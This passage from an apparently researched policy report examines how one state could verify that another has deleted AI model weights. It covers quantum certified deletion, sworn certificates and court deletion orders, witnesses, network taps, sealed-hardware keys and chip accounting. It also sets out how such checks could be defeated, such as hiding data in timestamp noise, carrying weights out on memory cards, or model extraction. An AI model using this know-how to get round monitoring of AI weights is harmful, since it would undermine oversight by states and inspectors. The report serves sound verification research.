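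To delete the message instead, the recipient measures all six photons in the diagonal basis before getting the key and sends the sender the results. Photons 2, 3 and 6 give 0, 1 and 1, which match the sender's record. Photons 1, 4 and 5 give random results, which the sender ignores. Measuring photons 1, 4 and 5 this way erases the values that hid the message, so the recipient can no longer recover it, even with the key. The proof of deletion is an ordinary string of six bits, which the recipient could send by email.

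Suppose a cheat wants to read the message later and so measures all six photons in the straight basis. That gives the correct values for photons 1, 4 and 5, and the cheat can read the message as soon as the key arrives. But the check photons now give random results, and the cheat has to guess 0, 1 and 1. Each guess is right half the time, so the cheat passes with probability 1/8. With *k* check photons and no noise, the probability is:

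**2^−k**

With 100 check photons, it is less than one in 10^30.

A more cautious cheat could measure only photon 1 in the straight basis and the rest in the diagonal basis. Without knowing the bases, the cheat might pick a check photon by mistake, but would often pass the check. The secret bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it depends on all the message photons and the cheat lacks the values of photons 4 and 5. Broadbent and Islam's full scheme uses a hash function to mix the values of the message photons for the same reason.

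Broadbent and Islam's proof has to cover every possible strategy, including measurements that treat many photons as a single system. It relies on an *uncertainty relation*, which limits how well anyone can predict the results in both bases. Leaving out a small allowance for error, it is:

**H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n**

*X* is the string the sender would get by measuring *n* photons in the straight basis, and *Z* is the string from the diagonal basis. The first term measures how hard *X* is to guess for someone who holds *E*, everything the cheat has kept. The second is roughly the number of extra bits needed to work out *Z* from *Z′*, the results the cheat sent. If those results match *Z* perfectly, the second term is zero, so the first must be at least *n* and the cheat's chance of guessing *X* is at most 2^−n. This bound holds regardless of the cheat's computing power.

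### Allowing for noise

Real equipment makes mistakes, and an honest recipient's results would seldom match every check photon. Broadbent and Islam therefore accept a proof of deletion if fewer than kδ of the *k* check bits are wrong, where δ is the tolerated error rate. A cheat who has measured everything in the straight basis now passes by guessing *nearly* all the check bits. The probability is the sum of the binomial terms for fewer than kδ errors:

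**Σ C(k, i) / 2^k, for all i < kδ**

With 100 check photons and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the cheat may get up to four wrong. There are about 4.1 million ways to do that, so the chance of passing rises from about 8 in 10^31 with no errors allowed to about 3 in 10^24. At a tolerance of 10 per cent it is about 2 in 10^18, which is still negligible, but at a tolerance close to 50 per cent random guesses would often pass.

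A cheat can also exploit the tolerance by measuring a few per cent of the photons in the straight basis and passing off the resulting errors as noise. The sender therefore has to use more message photons than there are bits in the message. For a tolerance δ, each photon can safely hide about 1 − h(δ) bits, where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). At 5 per cent, h(δ) is 0.29, so the sender needs about 1.4 message photons for each bit, plus a safety margin.

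Broadbent and Islam describe their scheme as feasible with current technology because the parties only have to prepare and measure one qubit at a time. This is true of sending and deleting, but a recipient who wants to keep the option of reading the message must also store the qubits undisturbed until the key arrives, which is much harder to engineer.

### Progress up to autumn 2026

Broadbent and Islam's scheme works for a single message, requires the sender and recipient to share a secret key, and lets only the sender check the deletion. Other researchers have removed most of these restrictions. Their results are theorems about what would be possible if quantum devices worked as described and certain mathematical problems were as hard as cryptographers believe.

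The idea of proving that one has given up a quantum message is older than Broadbent and Islam's scheme. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) traces it to Dominique Unruh, who designed an encryption scheme whose recipient could hand back the quantum states and so lose all access to the data. Hiroka and colleagues later extended certified deletion to *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Their method sends the quantum states together with an ordinary encryption of the key needed to decrypt them.

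Bartusek and Khurana showed that the same simple use of photons adds certified deletion to many kinds of encryption, and they strengthened the guarantee. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the private key to an ordinary public-key message and read it. In Bartusek and Khurana's scheme, a recipient who has only realistic computing power when producing the proof of deletion can't recover the message afterwards, even if they later gain unlimited computing power.

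In all of these schemes the sender needs quantum equipment. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) removes that requirement, so a customer with an ordinary computer can upload a message to a company with a quantum one. The method uses a function that gives the same output for two different inputs, where finding both inputs is practically impossible without a secret that only the customer has. The company's computer prepares a superposition of the two inputs with either a plus or a minus sign between them, and the sign hides one bit of the message.

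To delete the bit, the company measures the superposition, which gives one of the two inputs and destroys the sign. The company then publishes that input as proof. Anyone can check it by putting it through the function and comparing the output. An extension of the method lets the customer retrieve the message and have it deleted from the company's computer in a single procedure.

The customer and the company set up the superposition by exchanging ordinary messages, which the company can copy and which in principle determine the sign. Kalai and Raizes therefore think it unlikely that any method relying on ordinary communication could protect a deleted message against someone with unlimited computing power. Their scheme's security depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem known as *learning with errors*, which researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

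The number of qubits required has also fallen. According to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), earlier schemes that met the strictest standard without idealised assumptions needed many qubits for each bit of the message, and more as the required level of security rose. At 128 qubits per bit, the 2-terabyte file of weights would take about 2 quadrillion qubits. Chung and colleagues prove that long messages need only slightly more qubits than bits, which would be about 16 trillion for the weights, still far beyond any existing quantum computer.

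A sender could avoid most of this by encrypting the weights with an ordinary 256-bit key and using certified deletion only for that key. The quantum part would then be tiny. But the recipient could keep the encrypted weights forever, and the proof of deletion would be useful only until someone broke the ordinary encryption.

All 50 American states require companies to tell people promptly about data breaches that affect their personal information, but this is hard to enforce when copying leaves no trace. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) describes a test in which a company with a quantum computer proves to a customer with an ordinary one that nobody has stolen the customer's encrypted data. Certified deletion could already show this, but only by destroying the data. The new test leaves the data readable, and the customer can repeat it as often as they like.

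In the test, the customer has the company prepare a second quantum state and link it to the stored one. The company then measures only the second state and reports the result. The customer can tell from the result whether the stored state is still intact. The measurement alters the stored state slightly, in a way the customer knows and can correct for when decrypting.

In the security definition, a hacker breaks into the company, takes whatever they like, and then gets the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The theorem is that the probability of the company passing the next test and the hacker also recovering the message is negligible. It assumes that *fully homomorphic encryption*, the version of homomorphic encryption that can handle any calculation, exists. In Goyal and Raizes's version, the customer needs quantum equipment for the first upload, but Kalai and Raizes have since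 removed that requirement too.

A proof of no intrusion could help with one of State B's worries, that somebody stole the weights before State A deleted them. But State A would have to store the weights only as encrypted quantum states. If it also kept an ordinary copy, a thief could take that copy without the test detecting it.

### What certified deletion can do for model weights

Certified deletion assumes that the recipient doesn't have the key until after the deletion. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Cheng and Guo, 2025) examines what happens when the recipient has it earlier. In the six-photon example, a recipient with the key knows that photons 1, 4 and 5 hide the message, and can read it by measuring them in the straight basis, which doesn't disturb them. The recipient then measures photons 2, 3 and 6 in the diagonal basis, gets 0, 1 and 1, fills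 the other three places with random bits, and sends the result as proof of deletion. The proof always passes, even though the recipient has read the message and can keep it as an ordinary file.

Anyone with a key that reliably reveals the message can read it and still prove deletion afterwards, because a measurement whose result is certain in advance doesn't change the quantum state. This is true of any such scheme, although Cheng and Guo present it as a weakness in Bartusek and Khurana's.

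Cheng and Guo therefore propose a scheme that is deliberately unreliable. The recipient has the key but must guess which basis the sender used for the message, and a wrong guess destroys the message instead of revealing it. Either way, the recipient can no longer produce a valid proof of deletion. They argue that no perfect version can exist. Developers would be unlikely to accept a file that half its users destroy by opening it. Even a perfect version would only show whether the recipient had opened the message, and couldn't remove it from the notes of someone who had read it.

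A state that has been running a model in the ordinary way has already had the key, so its proof of deletion would be worthless. Bartusek and Khurana describe a possible exception, which combines homomorphic encryption with certified deletion so that a server can prove it has deleted the data it worked on. The server would need a quantum computer powerful enough to run the whole model in encrypted form. Their guarantee also assumes that the server follows the instructions during the calculation, and they leave protection against a server that cheats then to future research.

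Certified deletion would be more useful for weights that someone has received but never used. Suppose a developer sends an encrypted model to a data centre abroad and plans to release the key once the two governments sign an agreement. If the talks collapse, the data centre could prove that it had deleted the model, and the developer would not have to worry about the key leaking years later.

But this proof protects the developer, who sent the file, against the data centre, which received it. The developer had the weights in readable form before encrypting them, and the protocol doesn't check whether it keeps them. State A trained its model, so it is in the developer's position. It could encode its 2-terabyte file in quantum states, delete those states and give State B a valid proof of deletion while the original file remained on the forty drives.

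## Certificates, sworn statements and witnesses as evidence of deletion

Quantum certified deletion can't prove that a holder deleted a file they have already had in readable form. Courts and regulators often deal with such holders and have to rule without proof, so they usually ask the holder to sign a statement that the file is gone.

A signed statement of deletion adds no technical evidence, because a cheat can sign it as easily as an honest holder can. But a cheat who signs risks punishment if the truth comes out, while an honest holder risks very little. If that risk would deter some cheats from signing, State B learns something from a signature.

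### What a signature is worth

Let *s* be the chance that a holder who had kept a copy would sign anyway, and assume that every honest holder signs. If *p* is again State B's estimate beforehand that the holder kept something, then:

**residual doubt after signing = ps / (ps + 1 − p)**

If an honest state would always sign a deletion certificate, and one that secretly kept a copy would sign with probability *s*, a signature gives the same evidence of deletion as a search that finds nothing, with a detection probability of 1 − *s*. Suppose State B initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other state kept a copy. If nine cheats in ten would sign, a signature lowers that chance only to about 38 per cent. If one cheat in four would sign, it falls to about 14 per cent.

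A calculating cheat will sign a false statement of deletion if keeping the file is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the file is worth $100 million to the cheat and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, only a penalty above $2 billion would deter it. Stricter wording or a more senior signatory helps only if it raises the penalty or the chance of exposure.

The signatory may also be sincere and wrong. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a chief executive who doesn't know about a remaining drive can swear that none exists without committing a crime. An honest company with thousands of backup tapes can't be sure that nobody has forgotten one, so a careful lawyer will want to add "to the best of our knowledge" to its statement, even if every copy is gone.

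### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that it might have collected data about 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

After the Guardian reported on the arrangement in December 2015, Facebook removed the quiz and demanded that everyone who had received the data certify that they had destroyed it. Facebook said that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former contractor named Christopher Wylie all gave this certification. Wylie later told the Observer that he had only needed to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

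On 17 March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that copies of the data had survived. Times reporters had seen a set of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. British regulators searched its London offices within a week.

Facebook had relied on the certificates without inspecting anyone's computers, and the people who signed them risked little beyond losing their access to Facebook. The story became public because Wylie talked to journalists.

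In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and anything built from it, including "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the data. The company had already closed and entered insolvency, so the threat of a further fine gave it little reason to comply.

### The Guardian's drives

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. The British government wanted the Guardian to surrender or destroy its copy. After officials threatened legal action, on 20 July Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers that held the files in the basement of their London office. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched and took notes.

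This was about as strong as evidence for a local claim can be, since government experts watched the parts being reduced to scrap. But Alan Rusbridger, the editor, had already told officials that copies existed in the United States and Brazil, and the newspaper carried on reporting the story from New York. Officials therefore knew beforehand that copies would remain however thoroughly the parts were ground up. At most, the destruction could remove one place from which a foreign spy might steal the files.

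### Orders to delete models

A company that deletes unlawfully collected data can still use a model trained on it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes the FTC's Cambridge Analytica order as the first to extend deletion to such models. The agency has since used the remedy regularly, usually in settlements where the company neither admits nor denies wrongdoing.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. FTC (2021) alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely, and that it had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of former users and 90 days to delete any models developed from users' biometric information. For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement,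 sworn under penalty of perjury.

Everalbum could keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit required it to preserve, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and swear again once it had deleted the material. After a year it had to give the FTC a sworn report on its compliance with the whole order. If the FTC asked for more sworn reports or for access to records, the company had ten days to provide them. FTC staff could interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers or suppliers. The order was to last 20 years.

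These terms did not require anyone to read a drive or watch one being shredded. They gave the FTC ways to check Everalbum's claims later and gave the company a reason to tell the truth. The financial threat was modest at first because the settlement carried no fine. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, Everalbum would owe civil penalties only if it broke the order.

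The settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, shows how little a sworn statement can prove. The company's weight-loss app for children had allegedly collected data without parents' consent. According to FTC (2022), a court approved the order on 3 March 2022, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 million. A clause quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) also gave it 90 days to destroy any models built from the children's data and swear that it had done so. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had identified any such model, or even alleged that one existed. The company could have sent the FTC the same sworn statement whether it had no models or was hiding one.

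Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in its shops. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and again required a sworn statement. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or models, tell them to delete their copies, and demand written confirmation. It had to forward the replies to the FTC within ten days of receiving them.

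The Rite Aid order is the only one of the three that tries to trace copies held by others, and it depends on Rite Aid to name the recipients. If a listed recipient never replied, the gap would be visible, but a recipient left off the list would leave no such gap. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order, which the agency accused it of breaking, and it was in bankruptcy when it signed the new one. Neither fact suggests that the threat of penalties influenced the company much.

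The table sets out what each of these orders demanded, together with the book settlement described below.

| Case | What the company must destroy | Deadline | Evidence it must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Former users' photos, face data used without consent, and models built from users' biometric information | 30 days for photos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statements, then a sworn report after a year |
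| WW International (2022) | Models built from children's data, if any | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Facial recognition images, and data and models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement, plus outside recipients' replies |
| Anthropic book settlement (2026) | Pirated book files and copies made from them | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification |

Wilf-Townsend's main objection to model deletion as a legal remedy is that it can be wildly disproportionate. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company would have to destroy a model if any of the training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. The more valuable the model, the more a company gains by lying about its deletion, so a sworn statement from the maker of a small photo app deserves more trust than the same statement from a developer whose whole business depends on one model.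 As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew of no court that had ruled on the remedy.

### The pirated books

In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books. The company had built a library of more than seven million of them, according to Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

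Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the authors. The agreement contains a second negative claim, Anthropic's certification that it did not use the material in any commercial model. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline for destruction as 30 days after final judgment, with written certification.

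The court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Thirty days later was 19 August, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals, which could postpone the deadline if the agreement treats a judgment as final only after appeals end. Authors who left the settlement are suing separately, and the files could be evidence in their cases, so a duty to preserve them might conflict with the duty to destroy them.

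Some objectors asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval* reports that the judge overruled all 54 objections, so the models remain.

Anthropic's certificate will probably be easier to believe than a certificate about model weights, because the company would gain little by secretly keeping the pirated books. It can buy books lawfully and has done so on a large scale, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and destroying the paper. (The scans preserved the text, which would also have to be destroyed to support a claim that no copy remains.) A secret archive would expose the company to new lawsuits, and enough employees have probably handled the library of seven million books for one of them to notice if it were still there.

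### Asking the people who would know

A witness was decisive in the Cambridge Analytica case, and research on verifying AI agreements also gives witnesses considerable weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. It proposes that governments protect whistleblowers with guarantees such as asylum, and give them ways to report that withstand intense state surveillance. Inspectors would interview staff in neutral places, with the staff's safety guaranteed.

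The study argues that these methods have strong precedents and need no new technology. It estimates that governments could set up either in less than a year, while many of the technical methods it reviews need years of research. People can also answer questions about almost anything, whereas a technical check usually tests one narrow claim. By comparison, the Everalbum order let FTC staff interview only people who had agreed to an interview, and a lawyer could attend.

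The feasibility ratings are expert estimates of whether a programme could be set up and don't measure how often anyone would use it. The study is also mostly about activities such as large training runs, which involve far more people than hiding one drive.

Witnesses, like physical evidence, can more easily show that a copy exists than that none does. An insider who knows of a copy can photograph the drive or say where it is kept, but he can rule out other copies only in the places he knows about. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. His testimony did not settle the matter, although later findings largely supported it.

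### How many people can keep a secret

A simple model gives a rough idea of how likely a secret is to come out. Let *n* be the number of people who know it, *t* the number of years they must keep it, and *q* the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

**1 − (1 − q)^(nt)**

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure *q* in a 2016 paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know whether enormous supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He took three real secrets that had come out and estimated how many people could have known and for how long:

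- The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes used the agency's whole staff, about 30,000.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes counted up to 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Faulty forensic work at an FBI laboratory, with up to 500 people over about six years.

Grimes assumed that each secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, 30,000 people over six years makes 180,000 person-years. Setting (1 − *q*)^180,000 to one half gives *q*, the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, as about 3.9 in a million. Grimes's formula is slightly different and gives 4.1 in a million for PRISM, 4.2 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI. He used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators, and calculated that a plot with a 95 per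 cent chance of lasting five years could involve at most about 2,500 people.

The table applies the model to a secret that has to last ten years.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 1 person | 5 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest, rounded) | 0.004% | 0.02% | 18% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest) | 0.2% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 (for comparison) | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |

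Grimes's sample biases the estimate of *q* upward, because all three secrets came out and undiscovered plots can't be included. Counting all of the agency's 30,000 employees biases it downward, because most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 500 did, *q* would be 60 times higher. The paper also had a mistake in its treatment of groups that shrink as members die, but this doesn't affect groups of constant size like those in the table.

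The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people in one office share loyalties and fears, and leaders choose whom to trust with a secret. A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. Peter Buxtun, a health worker, complained to his superiors about the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966, but it ended only after he took the story to a journalist in 1972.

So 4 in a million is not reliable as a measurement. The comparison between five people and 5,000 is much more reliable, because as long as the chances are small, a thousand times as many people means roughly a thousand times the chance of a leak. For five people to have an even chance of leaking within ten years, *q* would have to be about 1.4 per cent, which is more than 3,000 times Grimes's lowest figure. Asylum and a safe way to report might raise *q* greatly, but State A would also pick its five people with that offer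 in mind.

Hiding a drive may take fewer than five people, since one technician can make the copy. An engineer might even keep a copy without telling the government, and State A's ministers could then honestly sign a false certificate.

Interviews are also limited by how few people may know about a hidden copy. Suppose 5,000 people work on State A's AI programme and five know about the drive. If State B interviews 200 of the 5,000 at random, it has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If each of the five has a one in ten chance of admitting the truth when interviewed, the chance that State B learns of the drive is only about 2 per cent. If State B instead interviews everyone who had access to the weights, and that is 100 people including all five who know, the chance rises to 41 per cent. A round of such interviews that revealed nothing would lower State B's doubt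 from 40 per cent to about 28. But State B would have to rely on State A for a full list of who had access.

The leak model can also be used to estimate how much a sworn statement deters lying, because leaks are one of the main ways false statements are exposed. Suppose the penalty for a false certificate is $1 billion. If 5,000 people know the truth for ten years, Grimes's lowest rate gives an expected penalty of about $180 million, which might deter a company. If only five people know, the expected penalty is about $200,000. A state may not face a court, and would instead weigh the collapse of the agreement or retaliation by the other side, but with five people knowing, the chance of exposure would be just as small.

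If State A ever uses the copy, more people will learn of it, because someone has to run the model and someone has to act on its answers. Until then, the drive can sit in the basement for years without anyone else hearing of it.

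## Which negative claims about model weights can be supported

State B will never get proof that no copy of the weights exists, but it can ask State A to support narrower claims. For example, inspectors can gather evidence that a particular drive is blank or that a data centre isn't running the model.

The table ranks seven negative claims about the weights from best to worst supported. The grades are judgements, not measurements. The last column shows whether an inspector who arrives only after the deletion can still establish the claim.

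| Claim | Support | Evidence | What it assumes | Easiest way it could be false | After the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This device no longer holds the file | Very strong | Inspectors overwrite the device, then watch a machine shred it | They know how much memory it has | Hidden storage inside the case | Yes |
| No declared device holds it | Strong | The same check on every listed device | Nobody swaps drives or moves the file during the check | A drive that left the racks earlier | Yes |
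| No more than N bytes left this site since date T | Fairly strong if N is much smaller than the file | Records of network traffic, and searches at the exits | The inspector controls the records and knows every exit | A memory card in someone's pocket | No |
| The weights were never readable outside sealed hardware | Moderate at best, and only for future models | Keys that chips generate and never reveal | The chips resist a state that owns them | Someone extracts the key or the weights | No |
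| The model is not being run at scale on monitored chips | Moderate to weak today | Chip counts, power readings, repeats of sampled work | The records account for nearly all chip time | A few servers' worth of unexplained time | Only from records made at the time |
| No public service or download is using it | Weak | Comparison of public models' answers with saved ones | The inspector can reach the service, and nobody has changed the model much | A private service | Yes, if someone saved answers beforehand |
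| No copy exists anywhere | Very weak, and known to be false for public weights | Witnesses and intelligence | Someone who knows of a copy would talk | One drive in a basement | No |

### Declared drives and servers

The claim that one device no longer holds the file can be supported nearly as well as the claim that a crew has cut up a missile. Inspectors match the serial number, run a proof of secure erasure, and keep the device in sight until it is shredded. Because the device may contain hidden storage, they should shred everything in the case.

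When the claim covers every declared device, inspectors also have to consider memory outside the drives. A data centre runs a model by loading the weights into the memory of its AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte file takes up at least 25 chips. That memory loses its contents without power, so the inspectors can clear it by shutting down every server before they start on the drives.

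Broken drives are a bigger problem. If a site has 10,000 drives and 1 in 100 fails each year, staff remove 100 drives a year, and some may go back to the manufacturer with most of their data intact. A list of the drives now in the racks would not include any of the removed drives.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards AI much smarter than people. Their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would count a broken or surplus AI chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. The same rule would suit drives. If State B adopted it, it would assume that a missing drive still held the weights.

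### What has left the site

A perimeter record can support the claim that no more than N bytes have left a site since date T. If N is well below the size of the weights file, the file can't have left during that time.

Harack and colleagues describe several kinds of *digital perimeter*, a boundary that data can't cross without the inspector noticing. The site might have no outside connections (an *air gap*), monitoring equipment on every cable, or hardware that uses keys from both governments to encrypt everything going out, so that neither can read it alone. All of these assume that inspectors have examined the equipment inside and found no other way for it to communicate.

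*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how State B could check data centres belonging to a rival, State A, proposes *network taps*. These are simple devices on the site's cables that calculate hashes of the passing traffic. State B receives only the hashes, and State A stores the traffic itself. State B then picks pieces of traffic at random, and State A has to produce data that match the hashes. A computer in an isolated room repeats the work that supposedly produced each piece and reports the result in a format both sides have agreed on. This lets State B check the traffic without reading State A's secrets.

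Suppose State A's site gives a million people ten answers a day each, and the average answer is 2 kilobytes. The site then sends out 20 gigabytes a day, or 3.6 terabytes in 180 days. That is more than the 2-terabyte file, so counting bytes can rule out a copy for only the first 100 days. The 500-gigabyte version with rounded weights could leave in 25 days of traffic.

State B therefore has to check what the traffic contains. Let N be 50 gigabytes, a tenth of the rounded version and about 1.4 per cent of the 3.6 terabytes. If State A had smuggled out that much in place of real answers, a randomly chosen piece of traffic would have a 98.6 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that 215 such pieces were all genuine would be:

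**0.986^215 ≈ 5 per cent**

With 430 pieces it would be about 0.25 per cent. These samples are small for an automated system, which would screen millions of jobs a day according to the working draft.

A careful cheat would hide the weights inside genuine answers. Harack and colleagues warn that data could leave in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of timestamps. If each answer carried 10 hidden bits, ten million answers a day would carry 12.5 megabytes, and the 500-gigabyte version would take about 110 years to leave. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 26 answers, so a perimeter record is good evidence about large files but almost none about small secrets.

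State B could also limit the speed of the connection. The site needs less than 2 megabits per second on average to send its answers, while a 10-gigabit cable could send the whole file out in 27 minutes. Harack and colleagues cite calculations that data centres running models need very little bandwidth to the outside, so a slower cable might not hinder State A much.

The cheat can also bypass the cables by carrying the weights out on a memory card. A card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, twice the size of the rounded version. The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles 16 metres long, but inspectors at a data centre would have to search people for memory cards. The working draft calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and every device they touch, along with sensors for radio and sound signals. AI developers' own site boundaries failed in 2026, so State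 B would have good reason to want its own equipment and guards at the data centre.

Someone outside can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *model extraction*, they ask the model a great many questions and train another model on the answers. The new model has different weights, so the perimeter record could still be accurate and the claim about the file true.

### Why the record has to start before the file

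Suppose State A finishes training in early March and inspectors install their network taps on 1 June. State A has had about three months to make a copy, which takes less than three hours. Even a perfect record from June onwards would contain no evidence about what data left the network in April, so better equipment can't solve this *starting-date problem*.

Nuclear inspectors also often start late, but they can reconstruct earlier activity, as they did in South Africa from its operating records and remaining uranium. Copying a file leaves no such evidence from which inspectors could work out whether earlier copies were made.

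A careful inspector would want the record to begin before the training run does, because a checkpoint saved late in training might be nearly as capable as the finished model. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and saves a checkpoint every day. If the record begins on day 95, State A could already have taken the checkpoint from day 94.

The MIRI draft gives states 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move their larger groups of AI chips into declared sites. That seems reasonable for moving heavy equipment, but it's also ample time to copy every model a country has. A perimeter around those sites could support claims about models that states trained there later. For older models, it could show at most that no further copies had left.

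Third parties sometimes have records from before T. If the holder is a company, its internet provider may know how much data the company sent each month, and an unexplained jump of 2 terabytes would be worth asking about. These records are less reliable if the holder is a state, because a state can pressure its internet providers. No provider's records would show that someone had carried the weights out on a drive.

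### Keys that never leave the hardware

Destroying the only key to encrypted weights would make every copy useless, but the key is also a file that State A can copy. A 256-bit key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough to write down by hand.

Deleting the key is therefore useful evidence only if nobody could ever have exported it. Otherwise State B must again ask whether a hidden copy exists, this time of the key, which is far smaller than the weights.

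To rule that out, a chip has to generate the key internally, have no command that reveals it, and decrypt the weights only in its own protected memory. State B also needs a reason to believe that the chip works this way. Manufacturers usually offer *attestation*, in which the chip uses a secret signing key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Anyone who extracts the signing key can forge the statement.

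*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the same weakness in chips that report their own location. It also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that rival governments won't trust commercial chips, because they would have to trust everyone who helped make them. Harack and colleagues add that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can, under certain conditions, extract data even when the chip has protected memory.

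State B could instead hold one of the keys itself. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which hardware at the training site encrypts all outgoing data twice, once with a key from each government. State A can copy the encrypted file freely but can't read it without State B's key. A data centre in a neutral country then checks the model, and if it passes, State B hands over its key.

Harack and colleagues mean this to pressure State A to cooperate with the checks, but it would also work as a form of deletion. If the model failed the checks, State B could destroy its own key, making every encrypted copy useless. State B wouldn't have to take State A's word for this, since it would know it had destroyed the key.

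The protection ends once State B hands over the key. Harack and colleagues suggest that State A could destroy all copies of its own key after recovering its data, so that nobody could decrypt the file again. State B would have only State A's word that it had done so. The scheme also doesn't cover a model that State A has already trained on ordinary hardware.

### Use on monitored chips

A stored copy of the weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, and inspectors can count chips. They can also compare a site's power use with the work it reports, and rerun a random sample of that work to check whether an approved model did it. These checks can support the claim that the monitored chips aren't running the deleted model at scale.

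The words "at scale" matter because even a small gap in the records can leave room for a lot of computation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 98 per cent of them. The remaining 144,000 chip-hours equal 200 chips running all month. At half their top speed, those chips could do about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is half the size of a training run that the MIRI draft would ban.

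The gap looks much larger if State B is worried about existing weights. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 500-gigabyte version of the model, so the 200 unexplained chips could have run 25 copies of it all month. Records good enough to rule out a large training run may fall far short of ruling out the use of an existing model.

Scher and colleagues similarly consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. One difference is that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors can therefore restrict chips to slow cables, which hinder training but still let the chips run whatever weights their owner loads.

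Inspectors can check past use only if someone recorded it. If network taps were running last year, State B can pick an hour from last March and ask State A for the matching data. If nobody had installed taps by then, State A's own logs may be the only record.

### Models that answer the public

State B can also look for the model in public. If someone is using the weights to run a chatbot, State B can ask the chatbot questions and compare its answers with the deleted model's.

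In 2025 Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese presented LLMmap, a tool that identifies which language model a service is running. It sends the service carefully chosen questions and uses a trained classifier to match the answers to a known model. It could tell 42 versions of language models apart with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using as few as eight questions.

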